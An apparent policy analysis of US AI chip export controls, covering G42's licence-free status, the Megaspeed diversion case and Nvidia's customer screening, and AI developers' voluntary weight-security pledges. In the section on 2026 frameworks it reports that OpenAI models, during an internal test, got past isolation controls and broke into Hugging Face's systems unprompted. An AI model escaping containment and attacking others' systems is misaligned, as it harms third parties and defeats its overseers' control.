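Just Security argues that the limits on Chinese companies' remote access to Emirati data centers came from the 2025 licenses, which no longer apply and so cannot supply the missing duties. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access probably restored some of those limits, because approval under the July rule does not override restrictions on end use.

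The agreement between the two governments may contain other duties. In March the State Department promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance," but did not specify who would have to demonstrate compliance or how. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) mentions the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion. It is more specific about money, stating that the UAE had reaffirmed its investment commitments, including the matching investments in American data centers.

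G42 is also bound by its 2024 contract with Microsoft, which reportedly requires it to keep Chinese firms from training AI models with Microsoft's technology. The strictest known duty to screen customers may therefore be one G42 owes to another company. But the reported term covers Microsoft's technology and might not apply to chips that G42 buys directly from Nvidia.

The remaining assurance is G42's own promise. After the rule came out, G42 said it "remains committed to" maintaining "rigorous safeguards." Its spokesperson told Semafor that the company had built them to "meet and exceed license conditions." For new chips, at least, G42 now promises voluntarily what a license used to require.

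Keeping the promise costs money. Alvarez & Marsal estimate that a full security program takes up a single-digit percentage of a large AI project's total cost. If G42 maintains every safeguard anyway, it will provide some of the evidence that earlier cases lack about how a company behaves when no license is at stake. But that evidence will be imperfect, because G42 may soon have to ask for approval again, and that prospect could influence its conduct until then.

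### The deadline of April 6, 2027

G42 and Core42 have approval for only about nine months. BIS explains that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they will have to apply to keep their status. Under the binding text, however, their approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so G42 would still need BIS to act even if it became a U.S. company in time.

Until then, the deadline may be the rule's most effective safeguard. In the *p × L > G* test, G42 stands to lose (L) license-free access to chips for a campus that may need more than a million of them, which would far outweigh the gain (G) from almost any single Chinese customer. The chance of detection (p) is the weak part, since G42 has no published duty to show its logs to American officials. The deadline also does not limit purchases before April, and G42 would keep the chips it had already received.

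In early September, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. TNW's summary also mentions creating a new company in the United States as an option. The executives had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions. According to Just Security, Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become an American company "mostly owned by U.S. investors."

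G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and Silver Lake. Sheikh Tahnoon remains its chairman and, according to House Oversight Democrats (2026), its controlling shareholder. American investment has evidently not been enough to secure lasting access to chips.

### What American ownership would secure

BIS did not define "U.S. companies" in the rule, though it describes the eight American firms on its list as headquartered in the United States. G42 might try to qualify by registering a company in Delaware, moving its head office or selling most of its shares to Americans. If American funds bought 51% of the shares but Tahnoon kept the right to appoint most of the directors, Americans would own most of G42 and he would still control it.

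A real transfer of control would help American investigators. American courts could reach the parent company's records, bank accounts and senior executives. BIS could subpoena documents without depending on the Emirati authorities, and prosecutors would have someone to charge. An American owner might also have other businesses, and so would lose more if BIS banned it from exporting.

But the data centers would remain in the UAE, where the Emirati government could pressure the staff or take over a building. American ownership would not make it easier to find out who was behind a remote customer's account. American companies also break export rules, as Silicon Graphics did when it sold computers to a Russian weapons laboratory.

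It also would not protect the data centers from attack. Iranian missiles and drones have hit data centers in the Gulf. Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March.

American ownership might also remove the pressure of the deadline. The rule does not require the eight American companies to renew their approval, and TNW describes ownership as the only arrangement that "does not need renewing." If G42 joined them on the same terms, the United States would gain legal reach over the company but lose a regular occasion to review its conduct. BIS could avoid this tradeoff by requiring the same monitoring and reports from every approved company, whoever owned it.

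### What the United States received in return

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy object that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. They warn that stolen model weights may become a greater danger because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. In their view, control over compute is one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, and the administration gave it away for very little.

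Their description of G42's access as "near-unfettered" is fair for the quantity of chips but overstates how freely G42 can use them, since the prohibitions on end users remain. The broader objection is convincing. The administration could have stopped requiring a separate application for each sale while keeping the monitoring and reporting duties.

BIS gave mainly diplomatic and military reasons for the change. It cited the UAE's status as a major defense partner and its support for the American-Israeli strikes on Iran. It also noted that the UAE has its own trade controls and that BIS has an export control officer there working with local authorities. These are reasons to trust the Emirati government, but they are little evidence of whether G42 can detect a Chinese company behind a rented account.

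Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disputed what he called "inaccurate" commentary and maintained that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His claim is plausible because a company with license-free access has more to lose from a scandal than one still waiting for its first chips. But this deters misuse only if someone is likely to notice it.

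Democrats in Congress also suspected a conflict of interest. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision to ease the controls and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX still needs a license, so BIS can examine each sale and attach conditions. But BIS gave up much of its bargaining power when it announced, before seeing MGX's applications, that it meant to review them favorably.

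A company linked to Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty shortly before Trump returned to office, and in February 2026 the House Oversight Democrats asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate. Helberg denied that the purchase had won the UAE its chips, saying the United States wanted to export them anyway. TNW noted in September that nobody had made a finding of improper conduct.

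Lawmakers complained in an August 19 letter that the Commerce Department had given no evidence that the risk of diversion had fallen (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They also asked what criteria it had used and whether politics had influenced the decision. According to the same source, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified in July that he had not taken part in conversations about the UAE controls with World Liberty or the president's family.

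The approval criteria matter even if nobody acted improperly, but the July rule provides only a list of company names. Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to seek similar treatment, and BIS has not published a security standard that their companies would have to meet.

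## Megaspeed and Nvidia's screening of its own customers

Megaspeed, a neocloud in Singapore, received billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips without an export license. G42 had negotiated for years to be allowed to receive chips without a license, but most Singaporean companies did not need one until BIS extended the requirement to Singapore in November 2026. Before then, Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers decided for themselves whether Megaspeed was an acceptable customer. US investigators suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Megaspeed and Nvidia both deny wrongdoing.

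### How Megaspeed got its chips

In October 2023, the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later, a newly incorporated Singapore company took over Megaspeed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who later served as Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud partner. Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticized the H200 approvals, describes these events in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing on New York Times reporting.

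Megaspeed had no customers at the time and had never run a data center. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, enough for 19 servers at $300,000 each. But Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, committed to becoming its anchor customer, a large early client whose business helps a young company borrow. Megaspeed then raised billions of dollars and spent the money on chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, cites $4.6 billion in Nvidia hardware imports from 2022 to 2025. According to an October 2025 letter from the Office of Senator Cotton, the chips made up nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data center sales in a single year.

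One of Megaspeed's main suppliers was Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Nvidia could sell chips to Aivres without a license because the export rules did not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when companies would have had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule. An honest company would have had the same reason to buy before that date.

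The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). Late that year, BIS inspectors visited a Malaysian data center and reportedly found Nvidia servers still sealed in their crates, as if someone meant to ship them elsewhere (Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*). Megaspeed's busiest months of buying came after that visit.

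### What ordinary screening should have caught

Nvidia could have found reasons to doubt Megaspeed without the help of an intelligence service. The table lists the main ones, each with an innocent explanation that a salesperson might have offered. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes the mismatch between chips and data centers; the other signs come from McGuire, Cotton's letter and the account of the Malaysian inspection.

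| Warning sign | When a seller could have seen it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new Singapore owner, three weeks after the controls on Chinese companies | November 2023 | Young companies often reorganize before raising money |
| No customers, no experience and little cash | Before the first large order | A start-up can grow quickly with one big client |
| Nearly empty offices, and executives who mostly lived in China | On a visit | A cloud company needs few office staff |
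| More chips than its known data centers could hold | As the orders grew | New data centers were on the way |
| Servers still in sealed crates | On an inspection in late 2024 | The building was not ready |

None of these signs proves that Megaspeed was a front. But Nvidia could have found the first two in a company registry and a set of accounts, and those signs should have prompted it to ask who owned the new parent company, who was lending Megaspeed money and where the chips would go. According to Cotton's letter, James Tan, Megaspeed's chief executive in October 2025, lived in Shanghai.

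The answers might not have settled the matter. Even C4ADS, after studying corporate records, concluded only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia denied in 2025 that Megaspeed had Chinese ties.

Alibaba's role was ambiguous. A Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia remotely, so Nvidia could see Alibaba's commitment as a good explanation for Megaspeed's growth. But a company with little money of its own that buys chips for a Chinese client also looks a lot like a front.

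Nvidia's screening seems to stop some suspicious orders. After prosecutors charged three people in a separate smuggling case, the company told CRN that the complaint "shows that our due diligence process works well" (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). A refused order shows that the screeners can recognize some front companies, but not how many others they approve.

### What a seller has to know

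A sale to Megaspeed was legal without a license unless the seller knew of a fact that made one necessary, such as that Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China or that the company would send the chips there. Much of the legal case therefore depends on what "knowledge" means.

The export regulations define "knowledge" of a circumstance to include "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence," as senators noted in a letter to the Commerce Department published by the Senate Banking Committee. Investigators can infer this awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts it had or willfully avoided learning more. A sales manager who tells colleagues not to ask who owns Megaspeed could therefore have "knowledge" of the answer.

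Under BIS's guidance, sellers may generally accept what a customer tells them if there are no red flags. If a seller asks about a red flag and still has doubts, it should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS. One listed red flag is a customer with little or no business background, which describes Megaspeed in 2023 well.

The standard is demanding, but a violation is hard to prove. In the *p × L > G* test, p is the chance that BIS discovers a diversion and can prove that the seller knew. Suppose again that a seller makes 60 cents of profit on each dollar of chips, so the maximum civil fine deters it only if p is above 30%. If BIS discovers half of all diversions and can prove knowledge in half of those cases, p is 25% and the fine is too small to deter the seller.

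A seller that investigates its customers thoroughly creates records that prosecutors could use against it, while a careless competitor creates fewer. This gives the careless seller an advantage, even though the law bans willful avoidance to keep sellers from using ignorance as a defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on remote access reduces that advantage by requiring the chip exporters and data centers it covers to look into direct or indirect Chinese ownership of their customers, even without a red flag.

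### Nvidia stops selling, and chips keep arriving

In May 2025, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed the same month and interviewed Alice Huang.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), later explained the decision to senators by saying that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia's staff to look inside some boxes at its data centers, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). If that was the whole reason, the screening worked in this case, though late. Nvidia sent staff to look, met resistance, and gave up a large customer without waiting for proof. But the decision came shortly after the government had asked for Nvidia's records, so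 it isn't clear that Nvidia would have acted on its own.

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly gave a different reason, telling a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of the bad publicity around Alice Huang. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts this from a Bloomberg investigation.

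Megaspeed continued to receive chips. Malaysian trade records show that in November 2025 it imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million. McGuire thinks they may have come from Aivres, but no official has confirmed this.

Nvidia's "no sell" list is a private decision about whom Nvidia supplies, so it placed no legal duty on Aivres or any other server builder. None of them needed a license to sell to a Singaporean company. When no license is required, a customer refused by one seller can buy from another, and the first seller then loses revenue without protecting anyone.

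Nvidia had unusual power over Megaspeed's suppliers because every GB300 comes from Nvidia. It could have made its server builders promise not to supply Megaspeed, and threatened to withhold chips from any that broke the promise. Whether it tried is not publicly known. It would also have needed to know what the builders were selling. Bloomberg found that Nvidia, in figures it gave US officials, undercounted the chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners by 50,000, even though a chipmaker's records are supposed to be one of its advantages over the government.

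The refusal was also incomplete. Nvidia kept sending parts and replacement components to Megaspeed with the Commerce Department's permission, and Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2026.

A government blacklist, by contrast, applies to every seller. On November 23, 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's own ban, BIS added Megaspeed and related companies to the Entity List. It will review applications for licenses to supply them under a presumption of denial (Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026)). One of the seven listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

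### Jensen Huang's testimony

On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He blamed a complicated supply chain.

A senator asked Jensen Huang about Nvidia's oversight of companies that rent out computing power, including to customers with possible links to China's military. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang said it was hard to identify these users because "obviously they're not my customers." This is a fair point, and it weakens any proposal that relies on Nvidia's screening alone. But Megaspeed was a certified partner, so Nvidia had more opportunity to question it than it would have with an unknown buyer several resales away.

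In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) denied that Nvidia had supplied restricted chips to anyone it "believed was diverting or would divert chips to China." But a seller can violate the export rules by ignoring a high probability of diversion, even if nobody at the company quite believed it was happening. Nvidia could therefore be liable even if Huang's statement is true.

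The same testimony described a global team that evaluates sales, performs due diligence and looks for red flags. It also mentioned new oversight positions and tracking software, part of the compliance measures Nvidia had announced on November 30. But Huang added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership with the government. Nvidia has opposed many export rules, so this concession is more telling from its chief executive than from a supporter of strict controls.

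Senators doubted Huang's account of what he had known. In May 2025, when Commerce asked for Nvidia's records on Megaspeed, he had said publicly that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public. "It was not a lie," he replied, and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. He also testified that he first learned in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting them, but the press accounts don't give the month. If it was after May, that testimony is consistent with his public statement.

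Nvidia's later assurances are harder to reconcile with its ban. In mid-November 2025, five months after it had stopped selling to Megaspeed, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked the inventory and found everything in the right place. The next month it said it had checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but it did not give a number of chips. It told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

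### Conflicts of interest

Nvidia had a strong financial reason to approve Megaspeed. A compliance officer who objected would have been asking the company to give up nearly 2% of its data center sales based on an odd change of ownership and thin accounts.

Huang also had a personal conflict of interest. He has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, whom US officials reportedly suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, a claim Beijing rejects. He told senators that he had not volunteered information about his affairs to Nvidia's board, so the board could not have excluded him from decisions about her company on those grounds. Huang denies giving her confidential information, and it is not publicly known whether the relationship affected Nvidia's treatment of Megaspeed.

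Jensen Huang's role in the June 2025 ban is disputed. He told House investigators on December 1 that he did not learn of it until "quite a bit later." Teter testified under oath the next day that he had told Huang "right away" and that Huang had accepted the decision (Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026)). If Teter is right, Jensen Huang did not block the ban despite his relationship with Alice Huang. That would be some evidence in Nvidia's favor, but it would also make Jensen Huang's testimony less reliable.

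Officials may have conflicts of interest too. President Trump holds Nvidia stock, and Huang confirmed to senators that Nvidia had donated $25 million to the president's ballroom, a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales to China. The White House denies any conflict and says that outside institutions manage Trump's investments. Moving a decision from a company to a government agency does not guarantee a disinterested one, but Congress can at least demand the agency's records and summon its head.

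### What investigators have established

No court or agency has publicly found that Megaspeed diverted chips. The Entity List rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but Bot Mutiny notes that the rule does not say any diversion occurred. In a joint statement, the Departments of Commerce and Justice promised to prosecute Megaspeed for "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but announced no charges against the company.

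On the day of Huang's testimony, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. This does not clear them, because the investigation of Megaspeed continues. What Nvidia "knew" may depend partly on its correspondence with the Commerce Department, and a Republican senator has demanded letters that would show what officials told the company, according to Gioino (2026), *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*.

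Reporters have found restricted chips in China at companies linked to Alice Huang. Three of these companies bought nearly 400 servers, which went to data centers in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province, according to *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (The Straits Times, 2026), a republished New York Times investigation. Bloomberg separately found a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips at a Shanghai data center linked to her (The Business Times, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). It traced the rack to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte (Bonifacic, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, 2026). These findings are strong evidence that restricted chips reached her network in China, but weaker evidence that they passed through Megaspeed.

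The most important unknown is how many chips went to China. Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many Megaspeed had received, and McGuire found his answers evasive. A rough calculation shows how little of the total the press has traced:

- Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so 400 of them would hold about 3,200.
- The GB300s that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 cost about $45,000 each. At that price, $4.6 billion would buy roughly 100,000 chips.
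- The servers found in China would therefore account for about 3% of Megaspeed's imports, even if every one had come from Megaspeed.

The other 97% may be in Malaysian data centers, serving customers who were allowed to rent them. McGuire wants investigators to check the records of Nvidia and all its customers to find out which data centers received the chips.

### Did Nvidia fail, or did the rules?

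McGuire concludes that the hearings revealed a "massive compliance failure" at Nvidia and illustrated "the risks of outsourcing export control enforcement to private companies." One can reply that the government chose to leave these sales to companies. Sales to Singapore and Malaysia needed no license. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted large orders there, just as Megaspeed was finishing its biggest purchases. The rules also let Aivres buy chips in the United States and let Alibaba rent them abroad.

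Officials were unsure what their own rules prohibited. The Edge Singapore reported that in June 2026 some officials feared that Chinese companies such as Alibaba had been able to buy Nvidia's best servers legally in most countries outside China. If the officials who wrote the policy disagreed about this, Nvidia's sales staff could reasonably have been confused too.

The Commerce Department was also slow to act on its suspicions. Nvidia says it asked the government whether it had to cut off Megaspeed and was told no. According to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China. The department says its own "proactive monitoring" led to the investigation.

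This reply shifts much of the blame to Washington, but it doesn't show that company screening can replace a license. The Megaspeed case is close to a direct test of whether it can. For two years, sellers' judgment was the main safeguard on Megaspeed's purchases, and the sellers supplied billions of dollars' worth of chips to a buyer with several classic signs of a front company. Even if Megaspeed kept every chip in Southeast Asia, its sellers took a serious risk without the information to judge it.

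A license requirement would not necessarily have stopped the sales. BIS approved New Matrix to handle H200s although the company's registered office was an empty building, so government reviewers can miss the same signs. In Megaspeed's case, however, BIS was already suspicious in 2024. With a license requirement, it could have refused the spring 2025 orders without proving what Nvidia knew. Even without one, it could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List at any time, but nothing forced it to decide, and it waited until the scandal was widely reported.

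## Voluntary security pledges by AI developers since 2023

Since 2023, leading AI developers have publicly promised to protect their model weights from theft. These pledges are the weakest kind of commitment in this field because no other party can enforce them, whereas Microsoft could take G42 to arbitration, and because usually no outsider checks whether the company keeps them.

Weight security matters for chip exports because a developer that runs a model in a data center abroad must store the weights there, where a thief could copy them. OpenAI will face this risk if it runs its models at Stargate UAE, the cluster that G42 is building for it in Abu Dhabi. The July 2026 rule does not require OpenAI to protect weights there, and BIS never enforced the security standards in the AI Diffusion Rule. OpenAI's promises are therefore among the few published safeguards for any weights it stores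 at the site.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The third commitment covered "proprietary and unreleased" model weights. According to JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the companies promised to treat these weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff who needed it for their jobs, and set up a program to detect insider threats as strong as the one protecting their most valuable trade secrets. They also promised to keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", which left each company to decide what was appropriate.

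The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues. The Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the commitments a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations" (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

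None of the eight commitments concerned who buys chips or rents compute, so Nvidia could have kept all of them while selling servers to a front company.

### How well the companies complied

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the eight commitments. Three of the questions covered weight security: whether the company had cybersecurity practices for weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. For each question, they searched material the company had published up to December 31, 2024, and awarded a point if they found enough evidence that the company had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

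The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did best, with two of the three points each. (The paper also gives an average of 23%, from a table that awards Palantir full marks. But the text lists Palantir among the zeros, and 17% is the average that fits the text.)

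These scores measure what companies disclosed, so they may understate how well the companies protected their weights. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had not promised to publish their security practices, and a detailed description could help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models, so they had little to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits but argue that at least one company published enough to earn each of the three points, so the others could probably reveal more without much danger.

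The scores could also be too generous, because a company could earn a point by describing a safeguard that worked badly, and nobody inspected the servers. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge, since developers have commercial reasons to guard weights that were expensive to produce. It is therefore weak evidence about how safe the weights were, but good evidence that outsiders still had no way to tell more than a year after most of the companies had signed. In the *p × L > G* test, the chance that an outsider would detect a broken security pledge was probably very low.

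### Security terms in the 2026 frameworks

Developers have since made more detailed promises in their own safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities as their models improve. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. The table compares the main security terms in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks.

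| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of weights | Safeguards at least as strong as its "ASL-3" standard | Encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, and approval by several people for access |
| Outside checks | Expert review of its risk reports in certain circumstances | Commercial security audits and certification |
| Publication of changes | A changelog, with past versions online | A changelog within 30 days of a material change |

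In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft, mainly because of the risk that its models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. For more dangerous models, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry reach roughly the fourth of the research organization RAND's five security levels, but the company does not promise to reach that level on its own.

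OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, includes encryption of model weights in storage and in transit, but not while a model is running. If nobody can yet encrypt weights in use, as Brad Smith said in 2024, their security depends heavily on who can enter the data center and who works there. OpenAI promises "access controls and inspections" for the buildings that host its weights, but does not say who inspects them.

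Insiders are a greater worry abroad, where a foreign government may be able to pressure a data center's staff. Anthropic has narrowed its promise to protect against them. According to its version history (Anthropic 2026), its ASL-3 security standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. On May 14, 2025, the month it activated the standard, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The company still had an insider threat program, and was the only signatory to earn the point for having one in the compliance study. But after the amendment, a theft by a bribed engineer would not necessarily show that Anthropic had failed to meet its own standard.

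The outside checks are limited too. OpenAI relies on SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two common commercial security standards. CSIS researchers doubted that ordinary commercial security would stop state-sponsored attackers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a separate policy from April 2025, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on whether safeguards are sufficient. An internal safety group advises on the decision but cannot block it, though the board can reverse it.

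Anthropic appoints the experts who review its risk reports. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers. This is a useful improvement, but the reviewers assess Anthropic's reasoning about risk rather than testing security at foreign data centers.

One of OpenAI's published safeguards failed in the summer of 2026. The company had written in its May framework that it ran models in isolated environments with restricted outbound connections by default. During an internal cybersecurity test, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to attack it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging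 Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The incident is a reason to doubt that a written policy and an audit certificate are enough to judge a developer's security, although it did not involve a foreign spy stealing weights.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can also change its pledge. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if its models approached a new level of danger before it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. Its new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy also sets public safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

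Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- **Competition.** If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.
- **Uncertain thresholds.** Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either, and longer laboratory studies ended only after more powerful models were available.
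- **Little government action.** Anthropic had hoped that clear evidence of danger would lead governments to require safeguards from everyone. It found that federal policy had moved toward competitiveness and economic growth instead.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** RAND considers its highest level of security, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible", and expects that developers will need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

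An executive put the first reason more bluntly to TIME, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The reasons are plausible, and the last one is an argument for government involvement. But Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, had "not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise because it expected keeping it to be difficult. That is a serious problem for replacing licenses with pledges, because the government would need the promise most when it was hard to keep. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such pledges worthless.

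OpenAI reserved a narrower right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These terms are better than an unlimited right to revise because outsiders know in advance what would justify a change, but OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met.

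The right to revise pledges also weakens deterrence. A company that expects to break a pledge can change it first, which avoids a breach and reduces the loss (L) to some bad publicity. By contrast, Microsoft needs G42's agreement to change their contract, and it cannot change a license condition at all.

Not every revision weakens a pledge. Anthropic (2026) lists nine versions of its policy up to July 2026, including the one that gave the trust more power over outside reviews. In 2024 Anthropic also volunteered that it had finished a set of model tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the old deadline encouraged rushed work. The episode suggests that the company is fairly honest about its lapses but can easily relax a rule it finds inconvenient.

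Developers have sometimes slowed down without a binding promise to do so. After the Hugging Face incident and signs that an upcoming model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the training of its latest model by at least six weeks (Associated Press, *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

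These delays are probably the best evidence that developers will make real sacrifices for safety when no law requires it. But each company chose when to stop and will choose when to resume, and OpenAI acted only after its models had broken into another company's systems.

### From pledges to laws

Pledges have had some useful effects. Anthropic says its framework led its staff to build better safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions about weapons. The early frameworks also gave the industry a common approach, in which stronger capabilities require stronger protection, and gave lawmakers a starting point for legislation. California, New York and the European Union have since moved to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote its May 2026 framework to meet the Californian and European requirements, so it can no longer lawfully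 go without a framework, though it can still revise the details.

The developers want governments to go further. In October 2026, OpenAI asked governments to require developers, and the companies that host and run models, to secure the systems they control. Including the hosts would matter for chip exports, because a developer's good security practices may help little if a neocloud runs its models in a poorly guarded building. Anthropic wants third parties to decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate.

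### Why these pledges cannot prevent diversion

Even if AI developers fully kept their promises to protect model weights, most chip diversion would continue, because the resellers and shell companies behind it have made no pledges. OpenAI lists identity checks as a possible safeguard, but these apply to users of its models and would not reveal who was training a separate model on another company's chips.

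Signing a pledge also does little to show which companies a government should trust with chips. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included G42, which was then trying to persuade Washington that it had cut ties with its Chinese partners, and Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer that would need a license for advanced chips whether or not it kept its promises.

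Developers control where they store their most valuable weights and can refuse to use a data center with poor security. BIS could make that choice more dependable by writing a developer's own security terms into the license for the chips at a foreign site. The developer would then need the government's permission to weaken those terms.

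## Remote access to chips in data centers abroad

An AI developer can refuse to store its model weights in a poorly guarded data center, but it can't decide who else rents chips there. Until November 2026, the cloud company usually decided that alone, because US export law controlled sales of advanced chips much more strictly than rentals.

### Why renting escaped the controls

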